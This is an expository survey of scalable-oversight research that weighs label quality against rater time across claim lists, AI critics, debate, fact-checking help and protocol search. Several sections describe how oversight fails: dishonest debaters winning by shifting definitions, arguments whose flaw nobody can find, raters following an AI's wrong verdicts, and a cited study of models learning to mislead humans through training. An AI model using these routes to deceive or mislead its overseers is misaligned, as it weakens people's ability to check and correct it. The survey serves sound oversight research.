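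A second experiment with 36 people tested the features of DxHF. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63.0% without the grey shading. Each person made three comparisons with each version, so these percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 correct choices out of 108. The differences are far too small to show which feature matters. All three versions split the text into claims, so the experiment can't show whether splitting helped.

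Shi and colleagues also simulated raters, using a language model to score how helpful each text was. When they made the simulated raters erratic, every strategy based on claims beat the strategy based on whole answers. But their formula adds the claims' scores, although the text calls the result an average. If the simulation did add them, the totals for two answers would usually differ more than two single scores would, and that alone would make an erratic rater choose more consistently. The simulation is therefore weak support for the idea that splitting answers into claims helps unsure people.

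There is better evidence that splitting makes raters agree more. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. Some raters gave each summary a single score, while others judged it clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters from 14.0 to 7.8 on average, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since an average of many yes/no answers varies less than a single score. For the stories, the single scores also came from an earlier study with different raters. The two methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

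Krishna and colleagues then tested whether they could save work by judging only a random half of the clauses. This ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging every clause, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. A random half is good enough for estimating what share of a summary is faithful, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accept an answer that a single false claim would spoil, because half the time the rater would not see that claim.

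The splitting can also go wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees the quality of claims generated by a language model, and it evaluates them on five criteria, including completeness. If the software drops a false claim, a rater who works only from the list can't find it. Raters may also spend their time on trivial claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* separates main claims, which answer the user's question at least in part, from claims that only add related information. A rater with time for one check should usually check a main claim.

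### Would 18 more seconds have been enough?

Shi and colleagues let people take as long as they liked, so DxHF changed both the protocol and the time raters spent. Raters with ordinary text might have done as well if they had spent another 18 seconds on it.

A rough estimate from the drift-diffusion formula is that going from 61.6% to 66.3% accuracy takes about twice as much deciding time. If raters spent a full minute deciding with ordinary text, another 18 seconds would raise their accuracy only to about 63%. But if they spent 40 seconds of that minute on reading that didn't help them judge which answer was better, they had only 20 seconds of deciding time, and 18 more would raise their accuracy to almost 66%, nearly matching DxHF. The published averages don't separate reading from deciding, so both cases remain possible.

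*Much Ado About Time* gives a reason to doubt that extra time alone improves labels much. Its slower workers were only marginally more accurate. Time had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of activities that workers found, and of 0.036 with the share of their positive answers that were right. However, the workers chose their own speed, so these correlations are unreliable evidence of the effect of extra time.

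The 18 seconds may also shrink with practice. *In Crowd Veritas* found that workers became faster over the first few statements and settled into a steady pace after the fourth. The people who tried DxHF made only five comparisons with it, but nearly all had used ChatGPT before, so they were probably already familiar with ordinary text answers. A trial with fifty comparisons per person would give a better estimate of how much time DxHF adds once raters are used to it.

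A direct test needs at least three conditions: ordinary text, the list of claims, and ordinary text that stays on the screen for as long as people spend on the same question with the list. Paying for correct answers would discourage raters in the third condition from just waiting. A fourth condition could highlight one claim at random, to separate the effect of highlighting from the effect of choosing the claim well. The timing procedure in *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a study of how quickly people check claims against cited evidence, would suit this test. It times each item from when it appears until the annotator submits a label, doesn't let annotators go back, and balances the order of the systems across annotators.

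### An opponent that looks for the worst flaw

Even with rules and lists of claims, the rater still has to find the flaw. A second AI can find it instead. If training rewards that AI for pointing to the worst flaw it can find, the rater can also infer that the rest of the answer probably has no worse flaw.

Irving explained this to Clearer Thinking with the example of asking an AI which paper is best on some topic in psychology. To check the answer directly, a person would have to look at all the other papers. Instead, the person can ask a competing AI to name a better one. If it does, the person has only two papers to compare. If it can't, even though it would be rewarded for doing so, that is some evidence that the first answer was right.

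In his example for the Future of Life Institute, two AI systems each write a book of several hundred pages and then debate which is better. If one book has a subtle, malicious argument buried in the middle, the other system only needs to point to that passage. The judge reads a page or two and rejects the book, whereas debating the whole text word by word would take far too long. When its opponent is likely to find any bad passage, a system does best by writing a book without one.

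The same reasoning lets a judge accept an answer after hearing one objection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, one AI recommends Bali for a holiday and its opponent recommends Alaska. The opponent objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The first AI replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the opponent makes no further argument. The opponent could have raised the heat or the jet lag instead. But if it is good at predicting which arguments will win, its choice of the passport suggests the other objections would have failed too.

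How much evidence this provides depends on how reliably the opponent finds real flaws. Suppose half of all answers contain a serious flaw, and the rater catches it with the same probability as before when the opponent points to it. Suppose also that the rater never rejects a sound point. The table gives the probability that an answer is sound once the rater has checked one point and found nothing wrong:

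| How often the opponent picks the real flaw | After 3 minutes on the point | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 82% | 99% |
| 80% of the time | 73% | 83% |
| 10% of the time (a random choice among ten) | 52% | 53% |

Checking a random point, however carefully, hardly changes the starting probability of 50%, because the other nine claims remain unexamined. With an opponent that always finds the flaw, the same three minutes of checking provide strong evidence. In the middle row, even unlimited time on the point would raise the probability no higher than 83%, and only a better opponent could raise it further.

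The argument assumes that the opponent can find the flaw, which is doubtful if the opponent is weaker than the system it examines or shares its blind spots. Irving and Askell expect worse answers if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win. They hope that misleading arguments would still lose if the two sides are well matched. The argument also assumes that training rewards the opponent for finding real, serious flaws. If training rewards any objection that persuades the rater, the opponent may learn to make sound passages look suspicious.

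The rater must also be able to judge the point in the time available. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the mistakes of those below it, though they call this only an intuition. Some arguments may also be too tangled for an honest opponent to find the error, as in the physics debates that Barnes ran. The next section covers how well experiments with AI critics and debaters support these assumptions.

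Who chooses the point matters a great deal. AXRP's interview also covers GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of questions and 67% on part of another. The quotation saves raters a search, but because the answering system chose it, they learn little from it about whether other pages contradict the answer. An answer can be plausible and supported but still false. Irving said that one quotation isn't enough and that he planned to let an adversary respond with others.

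An AI could also show raters only the rules relevant to the case in front of them, as Irving suggested to Clearer Thinking. He expects future rule sets to be enormous, and Glaese and colleagues think that a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind at once. The AI might leave out the rule that the answer breaks, so it would be safer to use an opponent rewarded for finding violations to select the rules than the system that wrote the answer.

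Irving told AXRP that the reward model should be given the whole interaction, including any help the rater received. If a rater accepted an answer after checking only its seventh claim, the training data should include that fact. Otherwise the reward model will be trained as if the rater had judged all ten claims.

### Faults that no single point contains

Some qualities belong to an answer as a whole. A letter of condolence can sound cold even if each sentence is accurate and polite. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF isn't well suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One of their participants warned that raters who analyse the claims may never read the whole text, which can mislead them. For these qualities, a quick reading of the whole answer is probably better than a careful look at one part.

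Lists of claims are especially prone to missing omissions. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous side effect, every claim on the list may still be true. An opponent can handle this better by naming what is missing, as in the example of the best paper, which gives the rater something definite to check. To make this possible, a designer must let the opponent point outside the text as well as highlight passages in it.

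Two claims can also be wrong only in combination. For example, an answer might recommend a standard drug for a patient's pain and another for their heart condition, when the two are dangerous together. Ten claims form 45 pairs, so a rater who tried to check every pair in three minutes would have four seconds for each. By the earlier formula, the rater would catch a bad pair about 3% of the time. A pointer that can identify pairs would need to be right only 4% of the time to do better, but one that can identify only single claims would be of little use.

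Irving told Clearer Thinking that arguments often don't split cleanly into independent statements. He was particularly concerned about arguments in which each piece of evidence makes the conclusion only slightly more likely. A rater can confirm that ten such pieces are genuine and still not know whether together they are enough to support the conclusion, especially if several come from the same source. The opponent would have to point to how the argument combines them, and people find that much harder to judge than a single fact.

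Other faults appear only across many answers. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a system that never says women make bad scientists but rarely mentions a woman when users ask about notable scientists, though each answer follows the rule against stereotypes. On one test of gender stereotypes, training with human feedback raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the system always favours the stereotype. To notice such a bias, a rater would need to see many answers side by side, or statistics about them.

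A project that directs raters to one point at a time should therefore set aside some rater time for checking whole answers. It could take a random sample of accepted answers and give raters half an hour to read each one in full, without telling them which point the first rater checked. The share of these answers that are bad shows how often the one-point checks miss something. The faults show whether the designer needs a better way to choose the point, a new rule, or a separate question about the answer as a whole.

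## What AI critics and debaters add at equal rater time

An AI critic or debater that points to the worst flaw in an answer can spare a rater most of the checking, but only if it finds real flaws and the rater can judge what it finds. Since 2022, researchers have tested AI critics and debaters with human judges and with language models standing in for them. Very few of these experiments held the judge's time fixed. Reading a critique or a debate takes time, so this help may slow raters down even when it makes their labels more accurate.

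Help from an AI critic or debater increases the bits of information a rater provides per minute if it multiplies the information in each label by more than it multiplies the time the label takes. On balanced yes/no questions, help that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% can make a label take up to 2.3 times as long before the rate falls, but the limit is only 1.13 times if accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Help for raters who are already accurate must therefore add very little reading time.

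### Debate against a single adviser

The first tests with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose an answer under a short time limit. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, although extracts that people had picked from the text did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them. A tight time limit prevents help from improving accuracy just by making judges spend longer, but it also leaves them little time to weigh the arguments.

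Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had more success in 2023. They hired about half of the university's debate team to argue over stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Judges could not see the stories, but debaters could show them verified quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and debates were 68% as long as consultancies. If judging time is proportional to length, judges gained about three times as much information per minute from debates. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael adds that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates.

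In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor any arguments. Judges also became more accurate as the models got better at winning debates. In consultancy, accuracy fell instead, but Michael warned in the talk that the model acting as judge was far too easy to persuade, since it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time.

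Debate has also worked better than consultancy when judges start with firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people in the United States, recruited partly for their beliefs, to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate made them significantly more accurate and better calibrated than consultancy with a single AI adviser did, even when they held strong prior beliefs. Models told to judge as a person with a particular background were more accurate than the human judges.

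None of this establishes that debate is a good use of a rater's time. The judges in the story experiments had no other use for their time, since they could not read the stories themselves. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would finish one of those stories in 21 to 33 minutes. A project that can show its raters the source should therefore compare a debate with half an hour of reading.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the judge hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen, included a protocol called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser replies to the other. The judge was a model:

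| Protocol | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing a case for each answer was enough to gain 8.7 of those points on easy questions and 5.3 on hard ones. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. A human rater has to read every turn, so these results support using one short case for each side rather than a long exchange.

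### Critiques of work the judge can see

Raters can usually see the whole answer, so a helper has to improve their checking instead of revealing hidden text. At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw AI-written critiques of a summary spotted about 50% more flaws, though that figure doesn't adjust for time spent. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) applied the idea to code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than it made alone, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that the combined team did not outperform the model. The reviewers' time therefore went into filtering out false alarms, which is useful if a false alarm would reduce the reward for sound code.

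Debate has done less well when the judge can see everything the debaters see. At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate improved on consultancy by less than in the story experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own solution. This baseline was fairer than the usual consultancy because the proposer did not have to argue for an assigned answer.

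They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had done its own checking:

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
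| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Still, both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking are easy to test before paying for critiques.

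One programming problem shows how a critique can save work. The task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed code rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases, which passed, and accepted the code. The critic gave the correct bound and a failing case. With three nodes the smallest total is 5, but the code accepted a request for 3. The judge worked through that case and rejected the code. A person could check the case in a minute or two without knowing how to solve the problem.

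In another example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of checks, but for n = 0 it listed a special case that the code did not contain. It then dismissed the warning with high confidence because it had never run the program with n = 0. A rating form could prevent this by having raters enter the program's output for the critic's case before they give a verdict.

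Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues report in their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that in the successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not it saw later rebuttals. They suggest a shorter protocol, in which the judge sees the answer and one independent critique. Judges accepted wrong solutions less often (by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before, which is the improvement that matters most for a reward model. The judges were models, so there was no rater time to measure, but a person could clearly read one critique faster than a critique followed by rebuttals.

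### Better feedback in about the same time

The best evidence from people who spent nearly equal time with and without AI comes from a university economics course. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 11 teaching assistants used a detailed list of criteria to comment on essay drafts by 354 students. For the first assignment, about half of the assistants used an AI tool that highlighted the relevant sentences for each criterion, judged whether the essay met it, and drafted a comment. The others had the same criteria and a file of old comments, but no AI. The groups swapped for the second assignment.

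Assistants took about as long with the tool as without it. With the tool, they wrote 10.5 comments per first draft on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without it, and 15.1 on the second, compared with 7.5. Students' scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points between drafts when the assistant had used the tool, and by 17 when the assistant had not. Scores on a later quiz on the material did not differ.

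GPT-4o produced the scores using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions, so students may partly have learned to satisfy that procedure. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements. The times are also approximate, because the software measured from the first to the last action on each essay and missed any reading before the first click. Even so, the tool nearly doubled the number of comments, apparently without adding to the work as such an increase normally would.

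Interviews suggest that the tool saved assistants time by finding the relevant sentences and drafting comments, which had been much of their work. They used that time to check its judgements and overturned 11.3% of them. The tool tended to be too strict, which they preferred to leniency because they found it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to notice something the tool had missed. It would save less time for raters who only choose between two answers, since they have no comments to draft. It suits long pieces of work that experts mark against many criteria.

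### When the helper is wrong

An AI helper can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less useful if it leads them to repeat the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive chatbot messages and unsafe instructions to robots. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted. That answer was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% when raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, with its reasons, and 64.5% when an AI split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was sure of.

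Accuracy changed much more on items that the AI got wrong, falling from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. Those are the items on which a project most needs a person. Shi, Christ and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

In some cases, raters also took longer with AI help without becoming more accurate. One item asked which of two replies a worried screenwriter had preferred. Three unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds each, and all chose correctly. Three others worked through smaller questions that the AI had already answered, and its answers all favoured the wrong reply. These raters took 57 to 347 seconds each, and all chose wrongly. Splitting a judgement into smaller questions gives little protection against the AI's mistakes if the AI also answers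 those questions, because the rater is then mostly reading the AI's opinion.

Planting errors is a more direct test. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed 26 of an AI's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a 1-to-5 scale. Twelve experts first scored the videos themselves on ten qualities, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point ones.

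Experts rarely copied the planted errors they missed. They revised 21% of their ratings on the altered items, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted error, or about 11 ratings out of 312. They had already recorded their own scores, which probably made them less inclined to follow the AI. Asking raters for a judgement before showing them any help is therefore one possible defence, but they then have to judge twice and may ignore good advice as well as bad. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores, but no control group took a second look without AI, so the second look alone could have caused some of the improvement.

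The other defence is to show raters the evidence and keep back the verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters had to decide whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and right only 60.5% of the time:

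| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row.) Verdicts helped most when they were right but did the most harm when they were wrong. Quotations alone helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This fits the early reading experiments, in which extracts from the text helped judges but arguments did not.

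A designer might still want to show raters the verdicts of a more reliable AI. If the AI improved but the accuracies in the last two columns stayed the same, showing verdicts would beat showing only quotations once the AI was right more than 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's own verdicts would be more accurate than raters with either kind of help. Showing verdicts to raters would therefore give the most accurate labels only in the narrow range between these two figures. The exact range would change on easier sentences, because the accuracies would change, but it is likely to be narrow wherever raters tend to follow the AI.

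Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Raters didn't repeat the AI's mistakes, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The fact-checker also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

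Every form of help slowed raters down, and quotations were among the slowest. On balanced questions, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% multiplies the information in a label by about 1.85, so quotations are worth showing unless they nearly double the rating time. Raters given quotations in a later round completed 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes each. That is 1.7 times the roughly 2.4 minutes that unaided raters took in the first round, but those raters judged all the sentences, including easy ones. The ratio is probably smaller on equally hard sentences, which would make quotations a good use of time.

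Quotations also seem to have improved accuracy more than extra time or extra votes did. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, unaided raters slowed down but improved only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. In the first round, the majority of five or six unaided raters was right on 71.3% of these sentences, slightly less often than a single rater with quotations. With the bonus, however, the advantage of quotations shrank to 3.5 points, which could also be chance.

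The advantage disappeared as raters gained practice. By a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A helper that is worth the time for new raters can waste their time or lower their accuracy a few months later, so a project needs to repeat the test as its raters improve.

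### Dividing the items between people and AI

When each item needs its own verdict, not just an accurate average, a project can also save rater time by sending people only the items that an AI is likely to get wrong. The project then has to decide whose verdict to accept.

Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when that share was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people:

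| Who judges | Accuracy | Sentences that people judge |
|---|---|---|
| People, without help | 80.6% | 1,918 |
| AI | 87.7% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% | 280 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with quotations | 91.3% | 280 |

People judging every sentence gave 5.5 ratings per sentence at about 25 an hour, which took roughly 420 rater hours. The 280 uncertain sentences would take 61 hours at that pace, or about 110 at the 14 an hour that raters averaged in the next round. Dividing the items therefore gave a result 8.7 points better than people alone in about a quarter of the rater time or less. This is the largest saving of rater time in any of these experiments.

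Some of the extra gain with quotations is probably due to practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In the last round, the divided protocol reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. However, a range of thresholds beat the AI alone.

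The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, and on people doing better than the AI on those items. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that unaided raters and Claude Sonnet were right about equally often on their safety tasks but made different mistakes. Always picking the better verdict would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%, but they couldn't find a rule for picking it. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below using only the raters or only the AI, whichever was more accurate overall.

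Confident mistakes were part of the problem. On tasks about deception and unsafe actions, three different rules all missed the same cases, about 59% of those where people could have corrected the AI, compared with 3–4% on the other tasks. In one set of household robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time, so a rule based on its confidence would never have sent those items to a person.

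A designer should therefore pilot the division of items between AI and people separately on each type of task, and have people judge some of the items the AI is confident about. If people often correct the AI on those items, the confidence threshold is unsafe, and it may be better to send people the whole category, even though that gives up much of the time saved. AI assistance can also make the division fail. The AI misjudged one trading message, with confidence low enough that every rule would have sent the message to people. Unaided raters judged it correctly, but raters who had seen the AI's candidate answers got it wrong, so sending the message to an assisted rater would not have corrected the mistake.

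### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of these helpers depend on someone being able to say where an answer goes wrong. This was hard in Barnes's physics debates, which she and Paul Christiano described in 2020, because dishonest debaters often won at first by being vague. They used a word in one sense, then switched to another when the opponent attacked it. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. AI systems, unlike people, are easy to copy. The copy doesn't know how the argument has gone since, so it can't adjust its definitions to suit.

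Cross-examination exposes what a debater is hiding, but it doesn't help when neither debater can locate the flaw in an argument. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is false, but all the steps look equally plausible. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step to attack, with a 1% chance of picking the false one. If the judge checks that step and finds it sound, the dishonest debater wins. A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would also reject sound ones, because a true conclusion may need 100 steps too. Checking every step at three minutes each would take five hours, and in harder cases each step rests on a long argument of its own.

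Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the false step. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound, so the judge has reason to doubt it even though nobody has found the flaw. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it gains nothing on average by disputing the estimates. When it bets that a random step's probability should be higher than 99%, it wins 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other.

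The example also shows the method's weakness. If the estimator gives each step 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 37% to 90%, yet few people or models can tell 99% from 99.9%. The proof that the protocol works therefore assumes that the honest side can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. Some true claims may have no such argument. The result is also theoretical, and Irving, who helped to devise it, still considers the problem unsolved.

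On some tasks, an opponent can refute a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it. The critic in the tree problem only had to give an input on which the code failed, which would have refuted any argument that the code was correct, however long. Programs, numerical predictions and claims that something never happens can all be refuted this way. A long causal argument about history or policy usually can't, so a rater has much less reason to trust one just because no critic has found a mistake.

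### Which help to choose

| Kind of help | Where it has raised quality | Effect on rater time |
|---|---|---|
| People judge only the items an AI is unsure about | Fact-checking, with an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy | Large saving |
| Drafted comments for each criterion | Experts marking long essays | About the same |
| One independent critique naming a fault that the judge can test | Code and logic puzzles, with models as judges | Not measured with people, but little to read |
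| Search results and quotations without a verdict | Fact-checking by raters with little practice | Slower, but probably worth it |
| Debate | Texts the judge can't see; claims on which judges hold strong views | Shorter than consultancy in one study; not compared with reading the source |
| The AI's verdict with its reasons | Items the AI usually gets right | Slower, and harmful when the AI is wrong |

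Only the first two rows have evidence from people that quality rose without more rater time, and in the second row a model did the scoring. For the others, a designer can test this by giving unaided raters the same total minutes. If an assisted label takes four minutes and an unaided one takes two, the assisted label should be compared with a single four-minute unaided judgement and with a pair of two-minute unaided judgements by different people. The designer should also score items that the AI gets right separately from items that it gets wrong. If assistance raises rater accuracy by ten points on the first group and lowers it by fifteen on the second, average accuracy will rise whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time, even though raters have become worse on the items where they need to correct the AI.

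## Searching for better protocols

Researchers have usually tested a protocol because someone happened to think of it. A project could instead search on purpose, by trying many protocols on questions with known answers and keeping the best. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Protocols that use the same rater time differ in the quality of their labels.
2. Researchers have tried only a few of the possible protocols.
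3. A better protocol improves every label the project collects afterwards.
4. Trials with people are cheap beside training runs, and people can stand in for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

If these hold, a project that needs many labels should spend some of its rater hours on search before it collects the rest.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is probably true, but few experiments have tested it directly, because most let rater time vary along with the protocol. Even if it is true, searching for a better protocol may take more time than it saves if the best untried one is only slightly better than the current one.

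There is plenty of evidence that many protocols remain untried. UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as untested, and notes that recent debate experiments with people have left out cross-examination. Its alignment team's list of open problems includes the basic question of how people should settle the disputed points that debaters bring them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies don't publish everything, so this may understate what they have tried. The large number of untried protocols also doesn't mean that many of them are good.

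The third premise is too strong, because gains can wear off. Quotations stopped helping fact-checkers once they had practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple protocols succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which every protocol's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate held up best. Designers should probably expect a gain to last for one generation of models and then test again.

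A careful trial with human raters can cost more than training a small model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes for each reading question and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, 1,250 judgements with about 72% accuracy cost roughly $3,200. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined that study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, and each of their training runs took about eight A100 processors for three days. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each run cost about $1,150. A trial with human raters still costs far less than training a leading commercial model, which is the comparison that matters to the companies that buy most labels.

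### People in place of future AI

The second half of the fourth premise comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In 2019, AI systems could not hold a serious debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could then find out which rules help a judge before anyone had built AI systems that could debate.

In informal trials of debate, experts argued about theoretical computer science before a layperson. In one debate, the judge took little part, misunderstood the question, and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so couldn't correct it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript afterwards picked the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but they took little effort to run and suggested that the rules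 should let judges ask questions. Barnes's later experiments with human debaters exposed the problem of arguments whose flaw nobody can find, several years before AI systems could have shown it.

A useful trial has to meet several conditions, some of which are hard to satisfy together. The experimenter must know the true answer, but the false one must be plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The full argument should be too long to fit in the debate, or one side could write it out. The debaters should have no "tells", such as hesitating when they lie, that an AI system wouldn't share. In a game where two people argued over a hidden photograph, a judge could expose the liar by asking both to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, but this wouldn't work on AI systems, which can lie quickly and fluently.

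The hardest condition to meet is that the debaters must play well. Irving and Askell want to know whether honesty wins when both sides use their best strategy. If the dishonest debaters are unskilled, honesty may win only for that reason. An experimenter can let debaters practise, pay them for winning and keep the most successful ones, but a better dishonest strategy may still exist. Some rules, such as cross-examination, also require copying a debater, so they don't work with humans.

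Models can now debate, so people no longer have to play every role. Human debaters are still useful for testing protocols that models can't yet carry out and tricks that models don't yet use.

### A search procedure

The designer begins by listing the choices that make up a protocol:

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| What the rater sees | Whole answer; list of claims; quotations from sources |
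| Order | Help first; rater's own judgement first |
| Who points to a flaw | Nobody; a written rule; the answering system; an opponent |
| Turns | One critique; critique and reply; longer exchange |
| Rater's questions | Allowed; not allowed |
| Time limit | 2, 5 or 20 minutes |
| Question asked | Which answer is better; is this claim true; how likely is it |

These options alone make 1,296 combinations, though some are senseless, such as those that include a reply but have nobody to give it. Training, rather than a trial, can settle some of the choices. Irving told AXRP that a debater rewarded for winning would learn by itself to ask what the judge thinks so far, because it benefits from finding out early that the judge has misunderstood. The designer would have to penalize the debater for using the rater's time, or the debater might ask constantly.

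The search can then go in four steps:

1. Pick about twenty protocols that differ a lot from one another, and include the current one.
2. Pilot each with about 100 judgements.
3. Drop the worst three quarters, and retest the rest with about 500 judgements each, on new questions and with new raters.
4. Compare the winner with the current protocol in a full-sized test, again with new questions and raters.

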